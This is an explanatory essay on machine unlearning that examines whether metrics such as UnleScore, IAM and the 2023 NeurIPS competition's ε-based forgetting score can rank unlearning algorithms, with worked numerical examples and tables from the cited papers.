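# Comparing machine unlearning algorithms by score: when a higher score means better unlearning

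## What does an unlearning algorithm do, and what makes one better than another?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. Much of the early work had a legal motive. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies erase their personal data, but a company may already have trained a model on that data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that lawyers and researchers still dispute how far the article applies to trained models. Researchers have nonetheless developed many unlearning algorithms, which they usually compare by running several on the same task and ranking them by a score.

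Suppose a company trains a program to guess people's ages from photographs, using 10,000 pictures from its users, and 200 users later withdraw theirs. Those 200 pictures are the *forget set*, and the other 9,800 are the *retain set*. The program trained on all 10,000 is the *original model*. If the company trains again from scratch on only the retain set, it gets the *retrained model*. This is the reference for perfect removal, because pictures that weren't used in training can't have affected the result. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues ran a competition with almost exactly this scenario at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) reports on the competition, which drew nearly 1,200 teams.

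An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and the forget set, often with some or all of the retain set, and returns a changed model that should resemble the retrained one. Removing the effect of 200 pictures from a model is harder than deleting their files from a disk, because training spreads each picture's effect over the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and mixes it with the effects of all the others, so nobody can isolate one picture's effect and remove it.

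### Retraining and its substitutes

Retraining solves the problem, but it is slow and expensive. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, and models have grown a great deal since. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for language models with billions or trillions of parameters. Each new batch of withdrawals also requires retraining again.

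*Exact unlearning* covers any method whose results have the same distribution as those of retraining. Some simple models have quick exact methods. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) presents two for k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around central points. These made deletion over 100 times more efficient on average. Quick exact methods are harder to find for neural networks. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With ten shards of 1,000 pictures each, a single withdrawal requires retraining only one of the ten small models. But 200 withdrawals scattered at random will almost certainly touch all ten shards, so all ten models must be retrained. SISA also requires the company to have trained its model this way from the start.

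*Approximate unlearning* edits the original model with little compute but doesn't guarantee full removal. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the model's error on the forget set. Another method continues ordinary training on the retain set only, relying on the tendency of neural networks to forget what they are no longer trained on. A third trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels. Rankings mostly cover approximate algorithms, because these can fall short of full removal by different amounts.

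### When two models count as the same

Two retraining runs on the same 9,800 pictures produce models with slightly different parameters if they use different random seeds. A seed is a number from which a computer derives its chance choices, which here are the starting values of the parameters and the order of the pictures. Retraining therefore has a distribution of possible results, and so does unlearning, because the original model it starts from also depended on a seed. The standard definition compares these distributions because a single unlearned model and a single retrained model may differ by chance alone.

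The definition requires that, for every property a model could have, the probability that unlearning produces a model with that property is close to the probability that retraining does. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small absolute difference beyond that limit. The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on any one person's data.

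In symbols, let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning algorithm. Then A(D) is the original model, A(D∖S) the retrained model and U(A(D), S, D) the unlearned one. For a set R of possible models, let p be the probability that the retrained model is in R, and q the probability that the unlearned model is. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every choice of R,

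p ≤ e^ε · q + δ, and

q ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

Let R be the set of models that are at least 90% confident of the right age for one withdrawn picture, and suppose that 20% of retraining runs produce a model in R. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 18% and 22% of unlearning runs must also produce a model in R. With ε = 1, the permitted range is about 7% to 54%, which is a weak constraint. Exact unlearning means ε = δ = 0. For most approximate algorithms, nobody knows the true ε, and researchers estimate it from attacks that try to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. At a fixed δ, the algorithm with the smaller ε is better.

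Some versions of the definition require the two inequalities to hold for every dataset and every forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues used a weaker version in the competition, which requires them to hold for only one dataset and one forget set. The resulting ε applies only to that dataset and forget set, so the same algorithm could have a small ε for forgetting one group of 200 users and a large ε for forgetting another.

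The definition does not require the unlearned model to fail on the withdrawn pictures. A retrained model will guess many of those ages correctly, because it has seen thousands of similar faces. Unlearning must remove the extra accuracy that came from training on the pictures themselves. The size of this extra depends on memorisation, which researchers define as the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The difference is near zero for a typical face but can be large for an unusual example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair", which a model will call a chair only if it trained on that picture.

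An algorithm can therefore unlearn too little or too much. *Under-unlearning* leaves some influence of the forget set in the model. *Over-forgetting* changes the model's behaviour on the forget set more than retraining would, for instance by making it wrong about faces that any decent age predictor would get right.

### Removal, utility and cost

Researchers judge an unlearning algorithm on three things: how closely the resulting model matches the retrained model on the forget set, how well it still performs on everything it was meant to keep (its *utility*), and how much computation the algorithm needs. Leaving the original model alone takes no computation and loses no accuracy, but it removes nothing. Resetting every parameter to a random value removes all influence of the 200 pictures, but the program can no longer guess anybody's age. Retraining does well on removal and utility but takes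 a lot of computation. Every approximate algorithm falls between these extremes, and improving one of the three often worsens another.

Utility and running time are fairly easy to measure. For a classifier, researchers measure accuracy on the retain set and on fresh test data, and they time the run. The NeurIPS competition required entries to finish within roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes. Removal is much harder to measure. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, by Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, describes two common proxies for it. One is accuracy on the forget set, which should match the retrained model's accuracy rather than fall to zero. The other is a *membership inference attack*, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data.

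*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either an example from the training data (a member) or a fresh one (a non-member), and the attacker must say which it is. In a very simple attack, the attacker says "member" whenever the model's error on the example is below some threshold, because models tend to make smaller errors on data they trained on. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. A higher threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds.

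To test unlearning with the attack, researchers treat examples from the forget set as members and examples the model never saw as non-members. The algorithm passes if the attacker cannot tell the two groups apart.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because attacks with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how much they expose people. In their hypothetical example, attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time on everyone. Their average accuracy is identical, yet attack A exposes some people completely and attack B is practically useless. In practice, the simple error-based attack reached 60% average accuracy on an image classifier, but it identified no members when the threshold was strict enough to hold false positives at 0.1%.

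### Three aims under one name

Besides honouring withdrawals, "unlearning" can also mean removing a body of knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, or stopping the model from behaving in a certain way, whatever it knows. An algorithm that is good for one of these purposes may be poor for another.

Suppose all 200 withdrawn pictures show people in glasses, and 1,500 other pictures of people in glasses remain. A model retrained on the remaining data learns about glasses from the 1,500 and performs well on such faces, so an algorithm that honours the withdrawals should preserve that ability. If the company instead wants a model that never learned about faces with glasses, the 200 are only examples of what must be removed, and the right reference is a model trained on none of the 1,700 pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) call the removal of given records "untraining"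 and use "unlearning" for the removal of everything the records exemplify. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set. The two papers differ on terms but agree that researchers have been testing different problems with the same metrics.

Changing the aim of unlearning can reverse a ranking of algorithms. If the model memorised none of the 200 pictures, an algorithm that does nothing honours the withdrawals almost perfectly but removes no knowledge about glasses. Membership inference also can't show that this knowledge is gone, because an attacker may find no trace of the 200 pictures while the model's knowledge of the whole category is intact. A model that refuses every question on a topic succeeds if the aim is suppression, but fails if the aim is to match a retrained model, which would often give a partly right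 answer.

For knowledge and behaviour there may be no retrained model to measure against, partly because retraining is expensive. It would also require a list of every training example that contributed to the knowledge, which developers often cannot produce. Researchers who work on large language models frequently do not know what was in the training data, so their forget set may never have been part of it. The boundary of a concept is also a matter of choice. Bogen and colleagues ask whether making an image model forget Spiderman means leaving out only the copyrighted pictures or also photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Each answer gives a different retrained model and so a different standard of success. Behaviour is harder still, because the target is a policy about what the model should do, and a policy does not correspond to a particular set of training examples. Of four benchmarks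 that Yoon and colleagues review, TOFU and MUSE include a retrained reference model. The other two do not: RWKU, which tests the removal of real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge by counting wrong answers to questions on biological, chemical and cyber security.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK* that legal deletion may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's output.

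Even for individual records, resemblance to a retrained model is not a fully settled standard, because a perfect match can fail to protect the people whose data remains. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by Cohen and colleagues that, under perfect retraining, some tasks can be solved privately as long as nobody withdraws, but a few deletions unavoidably let an attacker reconstruct almost all of the *remaining* data.

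Developers train large language models in stages, and the order of those stages can change the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each copy. The copies diverged within a few steps, and their loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than 20% depending on the order. An algorithm that uses only the forget set and has no information about the order cannot, in general, bring all the copies to one retrained target. The result does not cover algorithms that also use the retain set.

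### Efficacy and the score that estimates it

Even with a fixed aim and a retrained model for comparison, no one can tell from the finished model how far an algorithm has removed the influence of the forget set, which is called its *efficacy*. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed why. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which averages over a handful of examples, and different handfuls can produce practically the same step. One can therefore take the record of a training run, replace every forget-set example with others that have the same combined effect, and arrive at the same parameters. Since the same model could have come from training with or without the forget set, the parameters alone cannot show whether its influence was removed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim to have unlearned can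 only be about the procedure.

The (ε, δ) definition is less exposed to this trick, because it compares whole distributions of results and because retraining draws its handfuls of training examples at random. But applying it in full would require unlimited runs of both procedures and a check of every conceivable property. Researchers have a limited number of models and take a few chosen measurements, usually of outputs. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, by steering the networks' internal activity, restored much of the supposedly forgotten information under most of them. Tests on outputs alone could not have shown that this information was recoverable, though its recovery counts against a method's efficacy only to the extent that a retrained model would lack the same information.

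A score is a number computed from such measurements to estimate efficacy, and it often includes utility as well. It can rise because an algorithm removed more of the forget set's influence, or because the algorithm changed the model only where the test measures it.

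## What is the argument that a robust score lets us rank algorithms?

Anyone who ranks unlearning algorithms by score assumes that a higher score comes from more complete removal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue explicitly for this assumption in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*. They propose UnleScore, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how completely an algorithm has unlearned a single training example. They argue that UnleScore allows meaningful comparisons between unlearning procedures because its scoring is robust. If one algorithm gets a higher UnleScore than another on the same task, they write, this "could indicate the superior unlearning efficacy" of the higher-scoring one.

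They use "robust scoring" in a fairly narrow sense. They retrained models, so that they knew which examples each model had seen, and then scored all the original training examples. The retained examples' UnleScores fell in a narrow band, and in most cases a cut-off below 0.4 separated them from the removed ones. Two rival scores, LiRA and UpdateDiff, spread the retained examples widely, with many of them close to the average removed example. LiRA is the membership inference attack from Carlini and colleagues' 2021 paper. It trains many "shadow" models on similar data to estimate how confident a model is on examples it hasn't seen. UpdateDiff is the difference between the LiRA scores of the original and the unlearned model.

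To rank algorithms, a score must give the same value to two models that have forgotten an example equally well, whichever algorithms produced them. Low scatter among retained examples is useful, but it doesn't show that the score meets this requirement. The experiment used to call the score "robust" involved only retraining, so it could not test the requirement.

### How UnleScore works

Wang and colleagues designed UnleScore for a company that wants to monitor its own unlearning. The company has no retrained model, but it can query both the original and unlearned models and knows which examples it used for training. For comparison, it also keeps some examples that neither model was trained on.

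The paper argues that membership inference attacks are poorly suited to checking unlearning, because researchers tune them to identify members with few false alarms, whereas a company checking its unlearning wants to identify non-members with few false alarms. Let A be the event that an example was in the original training data, and B the event that it is absent from the training data of the unlearned model. By Bayes' theorem, P(B|A) = P(A|B) · P(B) / P(A). The company rejects requests about examples it never trained on, so A is certain and P(B|A) equals P(B). The company then only has to estimate whether the unlearned model treats the example as a non-member.

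The calculation starts from the model's confidence in the example's correct label, f. Models are often more than 99% confident on their training data, which squeezes the interesting differences together near 1. The logit function spreads them out:

g = log(f / (1 − f))

A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. UnleScore then averages two quantities.

*L-Diff* measures how much more the example resembles a non-member after unlearning than before. Fit a normal distribution to the non-members' values of g under the original model, and let h_ori be the probability that a random draw from it exceeds the example's own g. The same step with the unlearned model gives h_unl. If h is near 0, the model is more confident on the example than on almost any non-member. If h is 0.5, the example looks like a typical non-member. Then

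L-Diff = (1 + h_unl − h_ori) / 2.

*D-Liks* compares the change in the model's confidence on the example with the changes on non-members. Fit a normal distribution to the non-members' changes, and take the probability that a random draw exceeds the example's change. This comes close to 1 when confidence on the example fell much further than it did on non-members. Wang and colleagues compute it once from changes in g and once from changes in f, and average the two. For changes in f they measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which outliers affect less than they affect the standard deviation. Finally,

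UnleScore = (L-Diff + D-Liks) / 2.

None of this needs shadow models, so it is cheap. Scoring 30,000 pictures took 11 seconds, against 262 for LiRA.

This example uses invented numbers for one withdrawn picture from the age-guessing program. The original model is 99% confident of the right age group. I assume for simplicity that, for every model, g on non-members averages 2 (a confidence of 88%) with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the non-members' changes average zero with a spread of 1 in g and 0.05 in f. The retrained model treats the picture like any other unseen face and is 88% confident. Algorithm A lowers the confidence from the original 99% to 95%, and Algorithm B lowers it to 20%. For Algorithm A, h_ori is 0.04 and h_unl is 0.26, so L-Diff is (1 + 0.26 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.61.

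| Model | Confidence | L-Diff | D-Liks | UnleScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Retrained model | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Algorithm B | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Algorithm A under-unlearns slightly and correctly scores below the retrained model. Algorithm B gets the highest score, even though its confidence differs from the retrained model's by 68 percentage points, compared with only 7 for Algorithm A.

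Whatever the numbers, if the original model and the non-members stay fixed, any further drop in confidence on the example raises h_unl and enlarges the fall that D-Liks measures. The score therefore keeps rising until confidence reaches zero, even after confidence falls below the retrained model's. The comparison with non-members helps guard against an algorithm that ruins the whole model, because confidence on them would fall too, but not against one that lowers confidence only on the forget set.

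### What the argument needs

Written out as premises, the argument is that a higher score means better unlearning if

- the score puts known degrees of unlearning in the right order;
- it does so whatever procedure produced the model;
- the algorithms worked on the same task.

Even with all three in place, the conclusion holds only for scores up to the retrained model's. Above that, a higher score may mean more over-forgetting, as with Algorithm B.

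### Known degrees of unlearning

To test whether UnleScore orders degrees of unlearning correctly, Wang and colleagues built a model in which they controlled the degree. They used CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and treated five classes as the forget set. They first retrained a model on the other five classes. Then they fine-tuned it, at a small learning rate, on four of the forgotten classes, giving the first 10 epochs (passes through the data), the second 20, and so on, and left out the fifth class entirely. This produced six groups of pictures, with one fully retained, four partially unlearned to different degrees, and one completely removed.

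They numbered the groups 0 to 5 and computed the correlation between these levels and each score. The correlation was 0.830 for UnleScore but near zero for the two attacks, LiRA (0.032) and UpdateDiff (0.071).

The correlation of 0.830 alone can't show that UnleScore distinguishes one partial degree from the next, because Wang and colleagues do not report the group sizes. About half the training pictures belonged to the retained classes. If the calculation covered all of them, a crude score with only two values, one for every retained picture and another for every picture in the five forgotten classes, would also reach a correlation of 0.83. With six groups of equal size, the same score would reach about 0.65. Wang and colleagues' plots for four other datasets are better evidence. They found that the attacks' scores for the partial groups always overlapped and that UnleScore separated the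 groups more clearly, though they give no coefficients for these datasets.

Each degree also corresponded to a different class. Some classes are easier to forget than others, so part of the ordering could reflect the classes rather than the number of epochs. Rotating the classes through the degrees would have shown whether it did.

### From relearning to unlearning

Wang and colleagues made the partly unlearned models in this test by taking a clean model and training it on some of the forget set. An unlearning algorithm instead starts from a model that has already fitted the data, and may change it in very different ways. Gradient ascent, for example, may raise the model's error on the forget set above its error on unseen data. Fine-tuning a clean model on a class normally raises its confidence on that class, so we wouldn't expect the test to have produced anything like Algorithm B.

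The premise that the order holds whatever procedure produced the model is therefore an extrapolation. It might still be true, since two models with the same confidence on an example could retain the same amount of its influence, however they were produced. But in a counterexample from the same paper, fine-tuning a model on relabelled pictures gave those pictures high UnleScores without really removing their influence, though the scores of retained pictures revealed the damage.

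### Seven algorithms on five datasets

Wang and colleagues then used UnleScore to compare seven approximate algorithms. Two are the familiar methods of fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent. Fisher forgetting adds noise to each parameter, scaled by an estimate of how much that parameter matters to the retained data. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. Forsaken trains updates that suppress the model's memory of the forget set, L-Codec updates a selected subset of the parameters, and Boundary Unlearning shifts the model's boundaries between classes.

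The datasets were CIFAR10, the similar 100-class CIFAR100, shopping records (Purchase), hospital records (Texas) and location check-ins (Location). On each dataset, the algorithms had to remove randomly chosen examples, part of a class, or a whole class.

The resulting table ranks algorithms by a detection rate computed from the scores, not by average UnleScore. Wang and colleagues set a threshold that at most one retained example in 100,000 exceeds, and report the percentage of the forget set above it. The CIFAR10 models were trained on 30,000 pictures, so in practice no retained picture can exceed the threshold. The rate is therefore the share of forgotten pictures that score higher than every retained one, and a single retained picture with an unusually high score can change it.

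An average score and a detection rate can rank two algorithms differently. Suppose the highest-scoring retained example scores 0.75 under both algorithms. Under the first, every forgotten example scores 0.70, so the average is 0.70 and the detection rate is zero. Under the second, half of the forgotten examples score 0.80 and half score 0.40, so the average is 0.60 and the detection rate is 50%. The ranking claim does not specify which summary to use, so either algorithm could be the one that "achieves a higher UnleScore".

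The paper's appendix gives a second summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random forgotten example scores higher than a random retained one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Three of the fifteen combinations of dataset and task show how much the choice of summary matters. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination without a result.

| | CIFAR10, random: detection rate | CIFAR10, part of class: detection rate | CIFAR10, part of class: AUC | Texas, part of class: detection rate |
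|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 13.73 | 21.06 | 74.02 | 41.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.24 | 36.91 | 47.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 1.32 | 97.31 | 57.18 |
| Forsaken | 0.19 | 1.33 | 96.54 | 1.74 |
| Fisher | 0.09 | 0.08 | 49.94 | 0.07 |
| L-Codec | 0.05 | 1.23 | 94.22 | – |
| Boundary | – | 1.35 | 96.45 | 73.44 |
| SSD | 0.37 | 0.17 | 77.80 | 60.17 |

On the Texas task, four algorithms score higher than retraining, and Boundary Unlearning scores far higher. Retraining removes the data completely by definition, so a higher score doesn't always mean better removal. Wang and colleagues call Boundary's results on parts of classes over-unlearning (over-forgetting, in the terms used here), because its designers meant it for whole classes. They also count an algorithm as acceptable only if it scores between fine-tuning, as the floor, and retraining. That rule fails on this task because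 fine-tuning scores 47.41 and retraining only 41.63, and none of the other algorithms scores between them.

Only six results, in three of the fifteen combinations, are above retraining by detection rate: four on this task, one for parts of classes in Purchase and one for whole classes in Texas. Such results are more common by AUC. On parts of classes in CIFAR10, every algorithm is far below retraining by detection rate, yet five are above it by AUC. An algorithm that lowers the model's confidence on the whole class, including retained pictures, would produce this pattern. Forgotten pictures would outscore nearly all the retained ones, which gives a high AUC. But retained pictures of the same class would score just as high and keep the detection rate low, so the detection rate would be the better guide.

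The benchmark satisfies the premise of a common task fairly well, since within each column the algorithms start from the same original model and remove the same kind of forget set. The order changes a great deal between columns. When the task is to remove whole classes, gradient ascent has the highest rate of the seven on CIFAR10, at 75.45%, but a rate of 0.10% on Purchase. This is consistent with the ranking claim, which covers only a single task. The paper also reports variation between classes and over successive requests.

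Random removal is the hardest case to measure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the forgotten examples look just like the retained ones and a good model handles them about as well. Even after retraining, which removes pictures perfectly, UnleScore detects only 13.73% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR10. The approximate algorithms score between 0.05% and 0.37%. Even 0.37% of the 500 random pictures that Wang and colleagues removed when they validated the metric is fewer than two pictures, so a ranking based on such differences means very little. Random removal is also the task that most resembles the 200 users withdrawing their photographs. Wang and colleagues say that small removals from a class have the same weakness, and that a single UnleScore can reveal leftover memorisation but can't prove complete removal.

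### The successor: IAM

*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced UnleScore with a new metric, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM). The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium and has the same main title and authors as the earlier one. IAM estimates where the unlearned model's behaviour on an example lies between that of the original model, which has fitted the example, and that of a shadow model, which never trained on it and can only generalise from other data. It returns a *membership score* from 0 for pure generalisation to 1 for a full fit. Unlearning completeness is 1 minus this score.

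It first converts the confidence p into a response r = −log(−log p), which stretches the scale near full confidence in much the same way as the logit. A small adjustment, omitted here, keeps the values finite. It then places m evenly spaced levels between the shadow model's response and the original model's:

r_i = ((m − i) / (m − 1)) · r_shadow + ((i − 1) / (m − 1)) · r_original

At each level except the last, IAM fits a bell-shaped but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, to the responses expected there, and computes q_i, the probability that the unlearned model's response is higher than a random draw from it. The membership score is a weighted average:

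score = Σ i · q_i / Σ i, for i from 1 to m − 1.

Later levels get more weight because the early ones are unreliable. A model that has only generalised will exceed the first level about half the time by chance, and a plain average would count this as evidence of memory.

Wang and colleagues used 100 levels and a single shadow model in most tests. They could use a single model because their method uses the variation between examples in place of the variation between shadow models. In the documentation of their code, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), they recommend averaging over ten shadow models, since using only one doesn't show how much the result depends on that particular model.

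IAM is one-sided in the same way as UnleScore, because each q_i can only fall as the model's confidence falls. For the withdrawn picture, with five levels and a spread of 1 in the shadow responses, the formula gives membership scores of about 0.30 for Algorithm A, 0.09 for the retrained model and 0.00 for Algorithm B. Algorithm B again looks best. Its score is even closer to the retrained model's than Algorithm A's is, because the score cannot fall below zero, however far Algorithm B overshoots.

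### How well IAM measures partial forgetting

For a graded test, Wang and colleagues trained ten shadow models further on the original training data until they matched the original model's accuracy. They saved 20 checkpoints during this training and gave the examples at checkpoint i a true membership score of i/20. Every example passes through every level, so differences between classes no longer confound the test. But training again produced the intermediate models, so the test still provides little evidence about models that an unlearning algorithm has altered.

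They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order is entirely right. IAM reached 0.480 on CIFAR-10, 0.713 on CIFAR-100, about 0.65 on CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10) and 0.259 on Purchase. These were the best results among the methods they tried, although 0.259 is a weak correlation. UnleScore was not among those methods, and its 0.830 came from a different calculation on a different test, so these results don't show whether IAM is better.

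The results for RMIA, one of the rival attacks, show why a graded test is necessary. On CIFAR-10, RMIA detected random pictures removed by retraining with an AUC of 64%, close to IAM's 67%. But on the graded test its rank correlation was −0.359, so it tended to put the degrees of forgetting in reverse order. A metric that recognises complete removal may still fail to compare incomplete removals, which make up almost every result in a ranking of approximate algorithms.

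One test covers models that did not come from learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 7B on BBC news articles, then used prompts to make it act as though it had never seen some of them. Prompting left the parameters unchanged, so nothing had been removed. IAM correctly gave the supposedly forgotten text a high average membership score, about 0.90, compared with 0.33 after retraining. This supports the premise about procedures, but only for an easy case, because prompting changes no parameters and is therefore very different from gradient ascent or Fisher forgetting.

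### Does the ranking claim survive?

In 2024 Wang and colleagues dismissed AUC as not meaningful for their analysis, because two scores with the same AUC can differ greatly at strict thresholds. In 2025 Wang and colleagues call the full AUC ideal for testing a metric on retrained models, where the metric should rank every retained and removed example correctly. They now object to the usual strict-threshold rate for members, because it can be high just from correctly identified retained examples and miss the forgotten example that left the largest trace in the model.

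For approximate algorithms, however, they warn that AUC can mislead because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every forgotten example has a membership score of 0.5 and every retained one has 0.8, the AUC is perfect even though the forgotten examples are only half forgotten. They propose instead to measure how far the scores are from their targets, which are 0 for forgotten examples and 1 for retained ones.

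The ranking claim that survives is that a smaller gap between the targets and the *true* membership scores means better unlearning. Nobody can observe the true scores, so the ranking has to use IAM's estimates. The authors consider this reliable when the estimates are on the same scale as the true scores and the estimation error is small. Their graded test doesn't establish either condition, because a rank correlation checks only the order. The targets also don't quite fit retraining, where retained examples have a target of 1 but average between 0.62 and 0.81.

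Wang and colleagues benchmark the seven algorithms again, on whole classes only, and mostly classify them. An algorithm shows a risk of under-unlearning if its forgotten examples score above 0.1. For retained examples, the limit is 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy. They chose 1.5 from seven candidate values because it worked best on retrained models. This is a more modest use of the scores than a ranking, and it makes retraining the reference. Five of the seven algorithms show a high risk of under-unlearning on CIFAR-100, and two do on CINIC-10.

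The averages still imply a ranking, which for forgetting whole classes in CIFAR-100 is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. A good algorithm should have a high detection rate on the 2024 measure and a low membership score on the 2025 measure.

| | 2024: detection rate (%) | 2024: AUC (%) | 2025: average membership score of forgotten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
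| Fine-tuning | 71.39 | 99.52 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.19 | 99.20 | 0.59 |
| Boundary | 65.10 | 99.22 | 0.50 |
| Forsaken | 58.62 | 99.42 | 0.57 |
| L-Codec | 15.28 | 62.34 | 0.41 |
| SSD | 2.06 | 91.26 | 0.01 |
| Fisher | 0.26 | 50.30 | 0.01 |

The two worst algorithms of 2024 now match retraining, and gradient ascent has dropped from second place to last. The change of summary might explain the result for SSD, whose AUC was already 91% when its detection rate was 2%. It can't explain the result for Fisher forgetting, whose AUC of 50% means that UnleScore could not separate its forgotten examples from its retained ones. IAM separates them almost completely, at 0.01 against 0.83. Either the two metrics give different results for similar models, or Fisher forgetting ran with different settings. The 2024 paper suggests that a shortcut in its implementation may have weakened Fisher forgetting,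 but the 2025 paper describes the same shortcut. If the settings changed, the two benchmarks were not the same task, even though they share a dataset, a network design and the names of seven algorithms.

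## How can a score be built so that retraining comes out best?

Any score that keeps rising as confidence on the forget set falls shares UnleScore's weakness, because an algorithm can beat retraining by over-forgetting.

The extra drop in confidence can also reveal the withdrawal. Suppose other age predictors are about 88% confident on one man's face and the unlearned model is only 20% confident. Anyone who queries the model can guess that the company tried to make it forget him. Triantafillou and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", in which unlearning makes an example more noticeable.

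A better score measures how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one in either direction. This score ranks Algorithm A from the earlier example above Algorithm B, which overshot. Retraining has a distance of zero, which is the lowest possible, so no algorithm can score better.

It is less obvious what to measure the distance between. Parameters are a poor choice, because reordering a neural network's units can give a very different list of parameters without changing its behaviour. Outputs are better, but they vary with the random seed. If retrained models range from 80% to 92% confidence on a picture, an unlearned model at 84% may be a perfect match. Both constructions below therefore run the unlearning algorithm many times, let an attacker look for signs of incomplete unlearning, and give the algorithm a higher score the worse the attacker does.

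### The competition's forgetting score

For the 2023 NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues built a forgetting score, F, which estimates ε from the models' outputs. They ran each entry 512 times on one original model, with a different seed each time, and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

For each forget-set picture, each of the 1,024 models produces a confidence in the right age group, and the logit function spreads these confidences out. This gives 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones. The organisers then tried many simple rules for guessing whether a number came from an unlearned or a retrained model. A single-threshold rule assigns every number above some value to the set with the higher median. A double-threshold rule assigns every number between two values to the set with the sharper peak. They needed the second type because some algorithms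 produce a tight cluster of values in the middle of the retrained models' wider spread, and a single threshold separates such a cluster badly.

Each picture was treated separately because pictures differ in difficulty. If every model is about 95% confident on one face and 40% on another, pooling the two would hide the small differences between unlearned and retrained models behind the large difference between the faces.

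Each rule makes two kinds of error. Here the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule takes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. Let R be the set of models that the rule calls retrained. A retrained model is in R with probability 1 − FNR, and an unlearned model with probability FPR. The first inequality in the definition of unlearning then becomes

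1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The models outside R give a matching inequality with the two error rates exchanged. Solving both for ε gives the smallest value that fits the rule's errors:

ε̂ = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }.

Suppose δ = 0 and a rule misclassifies 10% of the unlearned models as retrained and 20% of the retrained models as unlearned. The first term is log(0.9 / 0.2) = log 4.5, or about 1.50. The second is log(0.8 / 0.1) = log 8, or about 2.08. ε̂ is the larger of the two, 2.08. The rule classifies retrained models as retrained eight times as often as it does unlearned ones, so e^ε must be at least 8.

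The picture's ε is the largest value any rule gives, because an algorithm should withstand the strongest attack. If a rule separates the two groups without error, ε is infinite. If a rule makes only one kind of error, the organisers discard it because they assume the other error rate is zero only for lack of models. With 512 models in each group, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite estimate is log 511, or about 6.24.

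### From ε to points

The organisers next convert each picture's ε into points. Their scoring document, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), divides the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5. A picture in the first bin earns 1 point, and the points halve with each later bin, so bin n earns 2 / 2^n points. The picture with an ε of 2.08 falls in the fifth bin, from 2.0 to 2.5, and earns 0.0625. F is the average number of points over the forget set.

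The later report on the competition prints a slightly different formula, in which n is ε / 0.5 rounded down. This numbers the bins from 0, although the same passage numbers them from 1, and it would give the picture 0.125 points. The scoring document lists the points for the first four bins, which shows that n needs an extra 1. The error would double every score, so it wouldn't change the ranking.

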